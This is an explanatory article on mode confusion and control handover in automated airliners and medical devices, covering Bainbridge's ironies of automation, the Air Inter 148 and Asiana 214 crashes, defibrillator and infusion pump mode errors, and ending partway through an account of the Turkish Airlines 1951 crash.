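# Mode confusion and control handover in automated aviation and medical devices

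## Modes, supervision and handover

Mode confusion is a mismatch between what an automated system is doing and what the person in charge of it believes it is doing or expects it to do next. It arises in machines that can behave in several ways, called modes, and that share control with a human supervisor, such as airliner autopilots, insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. Control handover is the transfer of control between a person and an automated system, or between two people or control stations. The two problems often occur together, because a person taking over a machine needs to know what state it is in, and those who are wrong about its state often find out only when they take over.

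### What a mode is

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it behaves and what its controls do. Designers use modes so that a product can do more things than it has room for buttons. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) trace the trouble with modes to the fact that several share one set of controls and displays, so the same press has different effects at different times. Designers of larger systems also use modes to provide flexibility. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) point out that pilots of an automated airliner have at least five methods of changing altitude. Pilots can pick whichever suits the situation, but they have to know how all of them work and keep track of which one is active.

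Mode confusion can also happen with a car's cruise control. On a highway one rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to about 40 miles per hour to match the traffic. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator to go at 60, which overrides the cruise control without switching it off. Some ten miles later, having forgotten that it was on, Degani took a downhill exit ramp and lifted off the pedal, meaning to coast towards a bend and a busy intersection. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control began applying power to hold it at that speed. Degani lost control of the car, but the intersection happened to be empty.

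The design made the driver depend on memory. Andre and Degani drew the system as a diagram of states and found that its switches looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on, with no speed set, or was engaged and about to resume. Even a driver who understood the design perfectly but had forgotten the last few steps could not have worked out from the controls what lifting the foot would do.

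### How a pilot supervises an airliner

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a standard breakdown of the cockpit equipment in its advice to aircraft manufacturers, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). The autopilot moves the control surfaces. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust. The flight director displays steering cues for a pilot flying by hand. These parts and the logic that selects their modes make up the flight guidance system.

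Pilots instruct the autopilot in two ways. On the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons below the windscreen, they pick a mode and dial in a target such as a speed, a heading or an altitude. They can also have the autopilot follow the flight management computer, which holds the whole route and works out the path and speeds to fly along it. The FAA treats the route-planning equipment as separate from the flight guidance system, but counts the link between that computer and the autopilot as part of the system. Depending on the mode, the autopilot may be following the panel or the stored route.

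An aircraft can also hold its speed in two ways. The autothrottle can add or cut thrust, or the thrust can stay fixed while the autopilot raises the nose to slow down and lowers it to speed up. The mode determines which method is used, and the FAA advises manufacturers to make it impossible to select both at once.

An active mode is controlling the aircraft, while an armed mode will take over when a certain condition is met. Suppose an airliner is level at 10,000 feet and air traffic control clears it down to 6,000. The pilot dials in 6,000 and selects a descent mode, which becomes active at once. On a typical aircraft, an altitude-capture mode is now armed. Near 6,000 feet it becomes active and starts to level the aircraft off, and shortly afterwards an altitude-hold mode replaces it. The vertical mode has changed twice since the descent began, without the pilot pressing anything. The FAA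 wants even the brief capture mode displayed because the pilot's controls may have different effects from usual during those few seconds.

This display is the mode annunciation, a row of short labels showing which modes are active and which are armed. A US airworthiness rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, requires manufacturers to provide it and to show transitions and reversions (automatic returns to an earlier or default mode). The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication because, as in the descent to 6,000 feet, the mode can change while the switch stays where the pilot left it. The FAA also recommends separate places and colours for active and armed modes. In the system that Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes, armed modes appear in white and active ones in green, and a newly active mode appears in inverse colours for ten seconds.

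The FAA calls the pilot's whole job flightpath management. *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance to airlines, lists flying by hand, managing the automation, and monitoring as parts of that job.

### Closed-loop medical devices

A closed-loop device measures the patient and uses the measurement to adjust treatment automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), divides such a device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator. In automated insulin delivery, the sensor reads glucose, the algorithm computes a dose and the pump delivers it. An anaesthesia machine can adjust a drug infusion based on the brain's electrical activity, and a ventilator can adjust oxygen based on the blood's oxygen level. An autopilot has the same structure, but it reads altitude instead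 of glucose and drives motors on the control surfaces instead of a pump.

The medical field uses slightly different terms for modes. Entrance criteria are the information about the patient and the device that an automated mode needs before it can begin. Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user as the mode ends. A device that detects a fault and stops automatic control enters a fallback mode, the counterpart of an autopilot disconnecting itself.

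The analogy with aviation has limits. The FDA warns that patients respond differently to the same dose, and that one patient's response shifts with illness, meals, other drugs and even a change of position. An aircraft is much more predictable. The supervisors differ too, since an airline pilot is licensed, on duty and sitting next to a colleague, whereas the FDA's list of possible medical device users includes physicians, nurses, family caregivers and patients. The person supervising an insulin pump is also the patient it treats, and may be asleep while it runs.

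The FDA expects automation to shift any user from an active role to a passive one. It asks manufacturers to plan for the possible effects: less vigilant monitoring, too much trust in the device's information, less awareness of the patient's condition and declining skill.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out most of that list, mainly for industrial process plants. Bainbridge argues that designers see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system, but can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody may have thought much about supporting. These include monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

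Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only been watching may start to perform like an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than average, because something has usually gone wrong by the time a person must step in.

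The operator also lacks a current picture of the system's state. People who control a process by hand keep in mind the results of their recent predictions and decisions, and this picture takes time to build. So someone who must act immediately has to rely on minimal information. This condition is usually called being "out of the loop", meaning that the supervisor has lost track of the system's state because they were not controlling it.

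Bainbridge argues that people are also poorly suited to monitoring automation. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also cannot check each of the computer's decisions, because the computer is used to make them faster, and from more data, than a person could.

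Bainbridge's remedies included short spells of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automation that fails obviously. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge based the argument on other people's studies, and most of the experiments on how pilots monitor their displays came later, but the argument has lasted well. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea of such ironies to human factors engineering itself, which relies on training, procedures, design and automation as remedies.

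### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with automation that fails. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied automation that works as designed while its supervisor misunderstands it. Their 1993 report contains an early version of their 1995 paper on mode error in supervisory control. Later work on the subject starts from the 1995 paper.

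Earlier research on mode error dealt with devices such as word processors that do nothing until the user acts. Cockpit automation can change mode by itself, either when the aircraft reaches a programmed target or to keep it out of an unsafe condition. The supervisor therefore has to track and anticipate the system, an ability that Sarter and Woods call mode awareness. They quote the researcher Earl Wiener on the three most common questions in an automated cockpit: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth, about how on earth the crew got into that mode. In their simulator study, only four of twenty airline pilots managed the automation entirely correctly during an aborted take-off.

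Three terms need keeping apart, and Degani's drive contains all of them:

- A **mode error** is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. Lifting off the accelerator on the ramp was a mode error.
- **Mode confusion** is the mismatch between the mode the operator believes is active, or how they expect it to behave, and what the system is doing. Degani was confused from the moment the cruise control slipped from memory.
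- An **automation surprise** is an action by the automation that the operator did not expect, whatever the cause. Here it was the jolt at 40 miles per hour.

Any of these can occur without the others. If Degani had braked on the ramp, the cruise control would have disengaged and the confusion would have had no visible effect. A confused supervisor may also make no wrong input but fail to intervene, which Sarter and Woods regard as a new danger of machines that act on their own for long periods. A faulty sensor can make an autopilot do something startling even when the pilot knows exactly which mode is active.

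The surprise can also come well after the confusion begins. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) illustrates this with an imaginary machine that has four modes and a user who knows of only three. After the second of four inputs, the machine is in a different mode from the one the user has in mind, but its outputs match the user's expectations until the fourth. An investigator who starts from the moment of surprise has to work backwards to find when the mismatch began.

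Bredereke and Lankenau also complained that, after more than a decade of research, it was still surprisingly unclear what a mode confusion was. Andre and Degani had similarly called "automation surprise" ill-defined. Counts of mode confusions, or of automation surprises, may therefore measure different things in different studies.

### Directions of handover

Control can pass from person to machine, from machine to person, or from one person to another. Any of these transfers may be planned, so that the recipient can prepare, or forced by an event.

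| Direction | Planned | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| Person to machine | A pilot engages the autopilot after take-off | An emergency system takes over from a pilot who has stopped responding |
| Machine to person | A pilot disconnects the autopilot to land by hand | An autopilot disconnects itself, or a medical device detects a fault and goes into fallback |
| Person to person | A control-room shift changes | One pilot collapses and the other takes the controls |

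Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects without warning has to take over without this preparation.

Aviation rules limit how much a transfer of control may disturb the flight path. In normal conditions, engaging or disengaging the automation may cause only a minor disturbance. In rare weather or after a failure, the FAA allows a larger one, but the crew should still be able to handle it without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

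Some transfers of control stay incomplete. A pilot can override an autopilot, which the FAA defines as opposing its actions without first disengaging it. The pilot and the autopilot are then both controlling the aircraft, as they were in the 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan.

### The time budget

Whether a person can take over successfully depends first of all on time:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time available**

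The time budget runs from the first sign that a person must act to the last moment at which acting still helps. That last moment can come well before the harm. An Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 had gone into a descent mode with its engines at idle, and by Sarter and Woods's account the crew discovered this ten seconds before impact. That was too late, because jet engines need several seconds to build up thrust from idle. The crew had probably missed the change on the mode annunciation, in which case the time budget ran out before they noticed the problem.

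Bainbridge sorted failures by how much time they give the operator to respond. If a process can keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual takeover is reasonable. A failure that is over within seconds, with no earlier warning, needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant. For failures between these extremes, a thoroughly drilled response can gain time, because the operator can begin it before fully understanding the fault.

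Good automation can reduce the time a person has to take over by hiding the first sign of a fault. Bainbridge called this camouflage. The automatic controller keeps correcting for a growing fault, so no trend shows until the fault is beyond control. The FAA describes this happening when ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings. The ice pulls the aircraft to one side, and the autopilot uses more and more of its available authority to hold it level. If the autopilot then disengages, the aircraft may roll and surprise the pilot. Under a principle it calls "bark before bite", the FAA therefore asks for an alert well before any such disengagement, so that the pilot can start responding earlier.

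Users of medical devices often have more time to take over than pilots do, but not all of it is usable. The body takes time to respond to a drug, so the user must act earlier, just as a crew must when the engines are idling. The FDA asks manufacturers to allow for this delay. An insulin pump may leave its user an hour to respond, compared with ten seconds for the Bangalore crew, but a user who sleeps through the alarm can lose the whole hour before noticing the problem.

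## Controls that do different things in different modes

The simplest mode errors involve a control with more than one function, such as a knob on an autopilot panel or the number keys on a drug pump. These errors can happen even when nothing is broken and the mode has not changed by itself.

### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. It flew into a mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had started the descent at the right distance from the airport, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). But the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. The correct rate was about 800, according to the Commission's *Facts established by the investigation*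 (1993).

The A320's control panel gave pilots two ways to set a descent. In vertical speed mode they chose a rate in feet per minute, and in flight path angle mode they chose the angle of the path below the horizontal. Both modes used the same knob and display window. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a descent at 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", while a descent at 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3".

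The two settings are related by simple trigonometry:

**descent rate = groundspeed × tan(descent angle)**

One knot is about 101 feet per minute, so an aircraft with a groundspeed of 145 knots covers about 14,700 feet each minute. On a 3.3-degree path, which has a tangent of 0.0577, it descends at about 850 feet per minute. The investigators' figure of 800 fits the slope printed on the approach chart, 5.5 per cent, which is a little under 3.2 degrees. In vertical speed mode, the same two digits make the aircraft descend almost four times as fast, which at 145 knots gives a path of nearly 13 degrees. The Air Inter aircraft was flying faster than 145 knots, and it hit the mountain on a path of about 11 degrees.

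The crew had planned a different approach and changed to this one late, to avoid a delay. While briefing it, the captain converted aloud the chart's slope to 3.3 degrees. The controller then gave them headings to fly. On the A320 a single button switched the horizontal and vertical modes together, pairing heading with vertical speed and ground track with flight path angle, so a pilot steering by headings was also in vertical speed mode. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to track and flight path angle before turning towards the airport, but the Commission of Investigation thought the captain might have put this off because headings were easier to follow in heading mode.

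After the turn, the aircraft was to one side of the approach path, and both pilots were busy correcting this when the time came to descend. The captain had to press the mode button in the middle of the panel, then turn and pull the knob on the right, but only the knob made the aircraft descend. The investigators argued that people under time pressure skip the steps that seem least necessary to the result, and here that step was choosing the mode. An identical button right next to the knob switched an altitude display to metres, so a pilot could press it and believe the mode had changed.

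The mistake was hard to see on the panel. The letters showing the mode were a third of the size of the digits, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. Airbus taught pilots to make a selection on the panel and then check it on the main flight display. That display showed the selected heading, speed and altitude, but not the selected vertical speed or angle. The aircraft hit the mountain 58 seconds after the descent began. About halfway through the descent, the captain noticed that the airspeed was high and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was rising. French rules did not require a ground proximity warning system, and Air Inter had not fitted one to its A320s.

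### How sure the investigators were

The flight recorders did not store which pair of modes was active, and neither pilot mentioned it. The Commission of Investigation had to work it out from the aircraft's movements:

- When a pilot switches between the pairs, the autopilot takes the aircraft's current heading or descent rate as its new target. During a manoeuvre this produces a small jolt. The recording had no such jolt from the last turn onwards, so the mode had not changed.
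- In a simulation of the flight, even the steepest angle the panel would accept, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute.
- The autopilot begins to ease off at a predictable point before it reaches its target. For a 9.9-degree angle this would have happened at about 1,965 feet per minute, and for a vertical speed of 3,300 at about 2,250. The recording showed it at about 2,250.

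They concluded from this that the aircraft was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode. They were less sure what the captain believed, and kept several explanations open.

| Explanation | Investigators' judgement | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The captain thought angle mode was active, after forgetting to switch or pressing the wrong button | Quite probable | Mode confusion leading to a mode error |
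| The captain knew vertical speed mode was active but set "33" from memory of the briefing | Quite probable | Mode error without mode confusion |
| The mode button failed, or the panel sent the autopilot a wrong value | Not very probable | Equipment fault |

The investigators considered it highly improbable that the crew had meant to descend so fast. They also considered whether a careless spin of the knob could have selected 3,300 feet per minute. One full turn changed the setting by 3,200, so this was possible, but the spin would have had to match the digits from the briefing by chance. An equipment fault was harder to rule out, because a panel on another Air Inter flight corrupted selected values eight months later. The investigators estimated that this fault occurred about once in a million flying hours. Reported incidents suggested that crews made this kind of selection error, and failed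 to notice it for some time, about ten times as often.

Two of the earlier incidents were very similar. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists an A320 that nearly landed three miles short of Gatwick in 1988 because its crew had set a three-degree path while in vertical speed mode. At San Diego in 1990, another A320 pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees and caught the error only after descending well below the proper path. The shared control therefore probably caused the Strasbourg crash, though the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary of the accident for engineers, also describes this explanation as not conclusively established.

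The French regulator warned airlines about confusing the two modes within a month of the crash, well before the Commission of Investigation's *Steps taken and additional recommendations* (1993). In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), the Commission asked for unambiguous units on the panel and for the selected value to appear on the main flight display. The two modes still share a knob, but the panel's later design, as the FAA describes, adds two zeros to the vertical speed, so the Strasbourg setting would now read "-3300". This helps in both of the probable scenarios, because a pilot who expects to see 3.3 gets four digits and no decimal point, whether the mistake was about the mode or only about the number.

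### Defibrillators

The same button on a defibrillator delivers two kinds of shock. If the heart is in ventricular fibrillation, quivering without pumping blood, the shock should come as soon as the user presses the button. If the heart is beating too fast but still has an organised rhythm, the user turns on synchronised mode, and the machine waits for the right point in the next heartbeat, because a shock at the wrong point can cause fibrillation. A user who has the wrong mode set can delay an urgent shock or deliver one at the wrong point in the heartbeat.

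Users sometimes leave a defibrillator in synchronised mode when the patient is in fibrillation. The machine then waits for a regular heartbeat that isn't there and may never fire. Each minute without a shock greatly reduces the patient's chance of survival. Edelson and Abella's *Resuscitation Errors* (2007) describes an FDA working group that reviewed 1,327 reports of defibrillator failures in the late 1980s, along with inspections and site visits. The group attributed most failures to users, and this was one of the common mistakes.

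The other error is to give an unsynchronised shock to a patient who still has an organised heartbeat. Many defibrillators make this error more likely by turning synchronised mode off after every shock, so if the first shock does not work, the user has to turn the mode on again before the second. *What Mistakes Can Be Made When Performing the Electrical Cardioversion Procedure?* (2024) reports on emergency teams in simulated cases at competitions in 2015 and 2019. Of the 63 teams that decided on a synchronised shock, 61 turned the mode on before the first one. With each further shock, a growing share of teams forgot to turn it on again, though they clearly knew about the mode.

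In *Usability study of two common defibrillators reveals hazards* (Fairbanks, Caplan and Bishop, 2007), 14 paramedics worked through four simulated emergencies on an older and a newer defibrillator. According to the US government summary *Studies examine emergency communication, use of defibrillators, and benefit of ED pharmacists*, one task was to give two synchronised shocks in a row. This revealed a problem that a test with only one shock would have missed. Overall, the newer machine was harder to learn but easier to use and more effective in an emergency.

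A defibrillator can deliver an unsynchronised shock even when the user has selected synchronised mode. *Shockingly Unreliable*, a case report, describes a patient whose defibrillator failed to detect the heartbeat correctly in that mode and delivered the shock at the wrong moment, which sent the heart into fibrillation. The patient survived after 26 minutes of resuscitation. To a bystander, this failure would look the same as a user forgetting the mode, so an investigator needs the device's record to tell them apart.

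### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a vein at a set rate, and many pumps let the nurse specify that rate in several ways. Suppose a nurse wants 50 drops per minute through tubing that gives 20 drops to the millilitre, which is 150 millilitres per hour. If the nurse enters 50 while the pump is in its millilitres-per-hour mode, the correct number takes effect in the wrong unit, as with the A320, and the patient gets a third of the intended amount.

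Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, tested a pump with four such modes on 12 nurses in a simulated intensive care unit. All 12 had used infusion pumps before and received training on this one.

| Mode | What the nurse sets | Average time | Failed operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drip | Drops per minute | 150 seconds | 9 |
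| Time-dose | Volume and duration | 134 seconds | 9 |
| mL/h | Flow rate | 69 seconds | 1 |
| Safe | Flow rate and a preset volume | 44 seconds | 1 |

Nurses had trouble finding the mode menu, and some did not understand the terms on the screen in time-dose mode. The differences between modes are probably smaller than they look, because the drip task came first and included clearing air from the line, and the nurses had had some practice by the last task. The time-dose task, 58 millilitres over 60 minutes, could also hide a mistake. A nurse who mistook the volume for an hourly rate would still have set the right flow. With a duration of 30 minutes, the same mistake would have halved the flow.

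Many unit errors begin before anyone touches the pump. For *How external and internal resources influence user action* (2016), Iacovides, Blandford and colleagues interviewed 17 nurses at a British hospital, 14 of whom later demonstrated how they set up infusions. The hospital's pump accepted volume in millilitres, time in hours and minutes, and rate in millilitres per hour, but doctors prescribed many drugs by weight. To give 420 milligrams of an antibiotic supplied as 500 milligrams in 2 millilitres, a nurse had to work out how much to add to the bag, which was 1.68 millilitres. Newer "smart" pumps can accept the dose directly from a stored drug library, which removes some of the arithmetic but adds another set of units that the nurse can confuse with the first.

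The drug selected on a pump can also act as a mode, because it determines what the other settings mean. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) includes a German report of a syringe pump programmed for the anaesthetic propofol but loaded with the painkiller remifentanil. The pump ran too slowly for hours, although it displayed "propofol" in small print and the syringe was labelled as remifentanil. In another case, intensive care staff received a patient with an unfamiliar pump designed for anaesthesia, which now held a drug that stimulates the heart. The patient accidentally received a large extra dose. Schulz and colleagues attributed this to a mistaken idea of how the pump worked. They based this judgement on a few lines of text, and their two reviewers initially agreed in only two thirds of cases on the level at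 which an error occurred.

Product recalls provide limited evidence about these errors, because manufacturers recall pumps for defects, and a pump that accepts 50 in the wrong units may be working as designed. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 of the most serious US recalls between 2001 and 2017 and found that failed components were the main direct cause. Incident reports also have gaps, which a later section covers.

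### Anaesthesia machines and ventilators

In some errors, the operator enters the right settings while the machine is in a mode where they have no effect. An anaesthesia machine has a selector that connects the patient to either a mechanical ventilator or a bag that the anaesthetist squeezes by hand. Anaesthetists often use the bag just after inserting the breathing tube, then switch to the ventilator. If they set the breathing rate and volume but leave the selector on manual, the patient receives no mechanical breaths, and a patient who has had a muscle relaxant cannot breathe unaided.

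An intensive care ventilator on standby can mislead staff in a similar way. In standby, the machine stays on and keeps its settings but delivers no breaths. Staff use it when they disconnect a patient briefly, for instance to change the tubing. They have to start ventilation again after reconnecting the patient, but seeing a lit screen with the correct settings can lead them to think they already have. Many ventilators also silence their breathing alarms in standby so that they don't sound every time staff disconnect a patient on purpose.

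The patient's oxygen level is a poor warning in both cases, because someone who has been breathing extra oxygen may have a normal reading for minutes after ventilation stops. By the time the reading falls, the staff have lost much of the time they had to act. Exhaled carbon dioxide disappears within a breath or two, so monitoring it gives them far longer to respond.

### Design responses and their side effects

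The A320's extra zeros are an example of giving each mode a distinct format. On a pump, the equivalent is to print the unit next to the number at the same size. Designers can also give each mode its own control, or at least make neighbouring buttons look and feel different. Separate controls use more panel space, and saving space was one of the reasons for having modes.

Another option is to stop a number from carrying over between modes. In 1992, the A320's autopilot did this by resetting the target to the aircraft's current motion at each mode change, so a pilot who dialled in 33 and then changed mode would not have kept the 33. But this protects only people who change the mode, and at Strasbourg nobody did. Designers can similarly make a pump clear or convert the number when the nurse picks a different unit, and researchers can check mathematically that an interface always does so.

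Defaults are harder to get right. A machine that returns to a known mode after each use spares its users from having to remember what the last person did. But it can also undo a choice that the user still needs, as when a defibrillator drops out of synchronised mode. The 2024 competition study suggests that manufacturers consider keeping the mode on after a shock. *What Mistakes Can Be Made When Performing the Electrical Cardioversion Procedure?* also acknowledges the possible cost: if the shock causes fibrillation, the user must turn the mode off before shocking again. The choice comes down to comparing two expected harms:

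- **If the mode turns off:** chance that the next shock should be synchronised × chance that the user forgets to turn it on × harm from a badly timed shock
- **If the mode stays on:** chance that the next shock should be immediate × chance that the user forgets to turn it off × harm from the delay

None of these studies measured all six quantities. The competition results suggest that users fairly often forget to turn synchronised mode back on. If the machine stays synchronised instead, the error is more obvious because the user presses the button and nothing happens, whereas an unsynchronised shock gives no such sign.

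Even an obvious error takes time to fix. In *Adverse Design of Defibrillators* (2008), Høyer and colleagues watched 72 junior doctors practise on a defibrillator during simulated cardiac arrests. In 5 of 192 attempts to give a shock, the doctor switched the machine off by mistake. Noticing the mistake and getting ready to shock again took 24 seconds on average. The fault was that the power button did the same thing in every state, switching the machine off even when it was fully charged and ready to fire. Requiring confirmation to switch off a charged machine would add a mode but would probably make the machine safer.

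A default meant purely for safety can also delay treatment. A defibrillator is dangerous to leave charged, so after a while it discharges itself internally. Edelson and Abella list this among the common causes of delay that the FDA group found. Users who held the charge too long had to charge the machine again before they could treat the patient.

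## Mode changes the pilot did not command

At Strasbourg the autopilot stayed in one mode for the whole descent. Autopilots and autothrottles can also change mode without anyone selecting the new one, which is called an indirect mode change. This can happen when the aircraft reaches a target or a limit, when a sensor gives a certain reading, or when the pilot moves some other control. Most of these changes are useful, like the altitude capture that levels an airliner off at 6,000 feet. The changes described below contributed to two accidents and two lesser incidents because they altered how the automation controlled airspeed.

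| System | Current mode | Trigger | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 autothrottle | Speed: adjusts thrust to hold the selected speed | The pilot selects "flight level change" on the autopilot | Thrust: sets thrust for a climb or descent |
| Boeing 777 autothrottle | Thrust | The pilot moves the thrust levers by hand, or they reach idle in a descent | Hold: leaves the levers where they are |
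| Boeing 737 autothrottle | Speed | The radio altimeter reads less than 27 feet, with the flaps out for landing | Retard: cuts thrust to idle |
| Boeing 737 autopilot, climbing in "level change" | Constant airspeed | The aircraft climbs through about 26,000 feet | Constant Mach number |

An aircraft that gets too slow will stall, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift to hold it up. Recovering from a stall takes height, and an aircraft about to land has very little.

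### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 of the South Korean airline Asiana hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and the pilot in the other seat was on his first flight as an instructor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The detailed times and speeds come from passages of the full report that James Albright reproduces in a case study.

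The runway's radio glide slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent without it. Air traffic control asked them to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and by that point they were about 400 feet too high. The pilot flying had set 3,000 feet on the mode control panel in case they had to abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around.

To get down faster, the pilot selected flight level change. In this mode the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. The panel was set to 3,000 feet and the aircraft was at about 1,550, so it began to climb. The nose rose and the thrust levers moved forward. About three seconds later the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle, and at 11:26:33 the autothrottle went into its hold mode. The autothrottle was still switched on, but its motors had no power and it would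 not move the levers again.

Hold mode makes sense in an ordinary flight level change descent, where the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. But this pilot had just disconnected the autopilot and was using the nose to get back to the correct path. The automation was no longer controlling the speed, but the pilot believed it was.

| Time | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
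|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | 1,550 | 172 | The pilot selects flight level change |
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 | 165 | The crew set a target speed of 137 knots |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is still too high |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | The speed reaches the target, with the engines at idle |
| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | The runway lights show that the aircraft is far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | A caution chime sounds |
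| 11:27:47 | 39 | 103 | The speed is at its lowest and thrust is rising |
| 11:27:50 | Impact | 106 | The aircraft hits the seawall |

For the first 42 seconds in hold mode, the aircraft was slowing towards 137 knots, as the crew wanted, so the problem did not show in the airspeed until it fell below that target at 11:27:15. Tests after the accident indicated that the crew could have avoided the ground by starting a go-around as late as 11 seconds before impact, which left them about 24 seconds to act. The instructor noticed the low speed about seven seconds before impact and thought that the autothrottle might not be working. By the time the instructor pushed the levers forward, it was about four seconds too late for a go-around to avoid the ground.

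The crew also came close to restoring the speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors at the same time returns the 777's autothrottle to speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. Both pilots remembered doing this, but the recorded data showed that the instructor's flight director stayed on throughout. According to the NTSB's board-meeting slides, *Operational Factors*, the 777 manuals did not mention that cycling the flight director switches could return the autothrottle to speed mode.

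### What the pilots had been led to expect

The pilot flying told investigators that the 777's autothrottle would maintain the selected speed whenever it was on. The pilot also expected it to apply full thrust at the minimum speed, as happens on the Airbus A320, which the pilot had flown as captain.

This was a reasonable guess, because the 777 has a similar function. If the speed falls too low, the autothrottle "wakes up" and adds thrust, even when it is disconnected. With the flaps set as they were, this should happen at about 124 knots, a speed the Asiana aircraft passed through some 20 seconds before impact. But the function does not work in hold mode, so, as Informa Markets points out, the autothrottle paradoxically protects against low speed when it is disconnected but not when it is connected and in hold mode. The trainee captain had seen the wake-up function in a simulator and been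 astonished by it. The demonstration was accurate, but it probably strengthened a false belief about what would happen in other modes.

Other pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge. Investigators asked four Asiana instructors which mode the autothrottle would be in after a pilot selected flight level change and pulled the levers back. Two answered correctly, one wrongly expected speed mode, and one did not know. In a partial dissent from the NTSB's findings, board member Robert Sumwalt described an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 who was alarmed by the same behaviour while testing a Boeing 787 in 2010. Boeing then explained it more clearly in the 787 manuals but, according to Sumwalt, did nothing for the 777. Asiana's chief 777 pilot said the 777 manual contained the information but the airline's training did not cover it.

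In submissions reported by AIN (2014), an aviation news outlet, Asiana criticised the autothrottle's design, while Boeing blamed the pilots' actions and their departure from procedures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. It listed the system's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as a contributing factor.

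There is good evidence for both accounts. At 500 feet the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast, so under Asiana's rules the crew should have gone around even before the speed became low. But the NTSB cited statistics showing that crews continue about 97 per cent of such unstable approaches to a landing. The confusing design also affected monitoring, since pilots who think the automation is holding their speed have less reason to check it.

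### Turkish Airlines 1951

A faulty sensor can trigger a mode change even when the crew use the controls correctly. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled on approach to Amsterdam and crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres from the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the start of the problem to a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground.

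The aircraft had two altimeters. The left one gave a height of minus 8 feet, although the aircraft was thousands of feet up for much of that time, and did not flag the reading as an error. The autothrottle normally used the left altimeter. The autopilot in use that day was the right-hand one, which used the right altimeter, which was working.

At about 10:24:20, the crew selected a descent mode to descend from 2,000 feet. The autothrottle went into retard mode, which normally cuts the thrust just before touchdown. According to *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010), from then on the autothrottle held the engines at idle as if the aircraft were landing, while the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the path to a runway several miles away.

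Both pilots' displays showed "RETARD". But the engines would have been at idle for a while even with a working autothrottle, because air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late. It was above the glide path and had to slow down and descend at the same time. The speed did not fall below the selected 144 knots until 10:25:23, a minute after the mode change. The crew were still going through the landing checklist. Under the airline's rules, they should have finished it by 1,000 feet or gone around.

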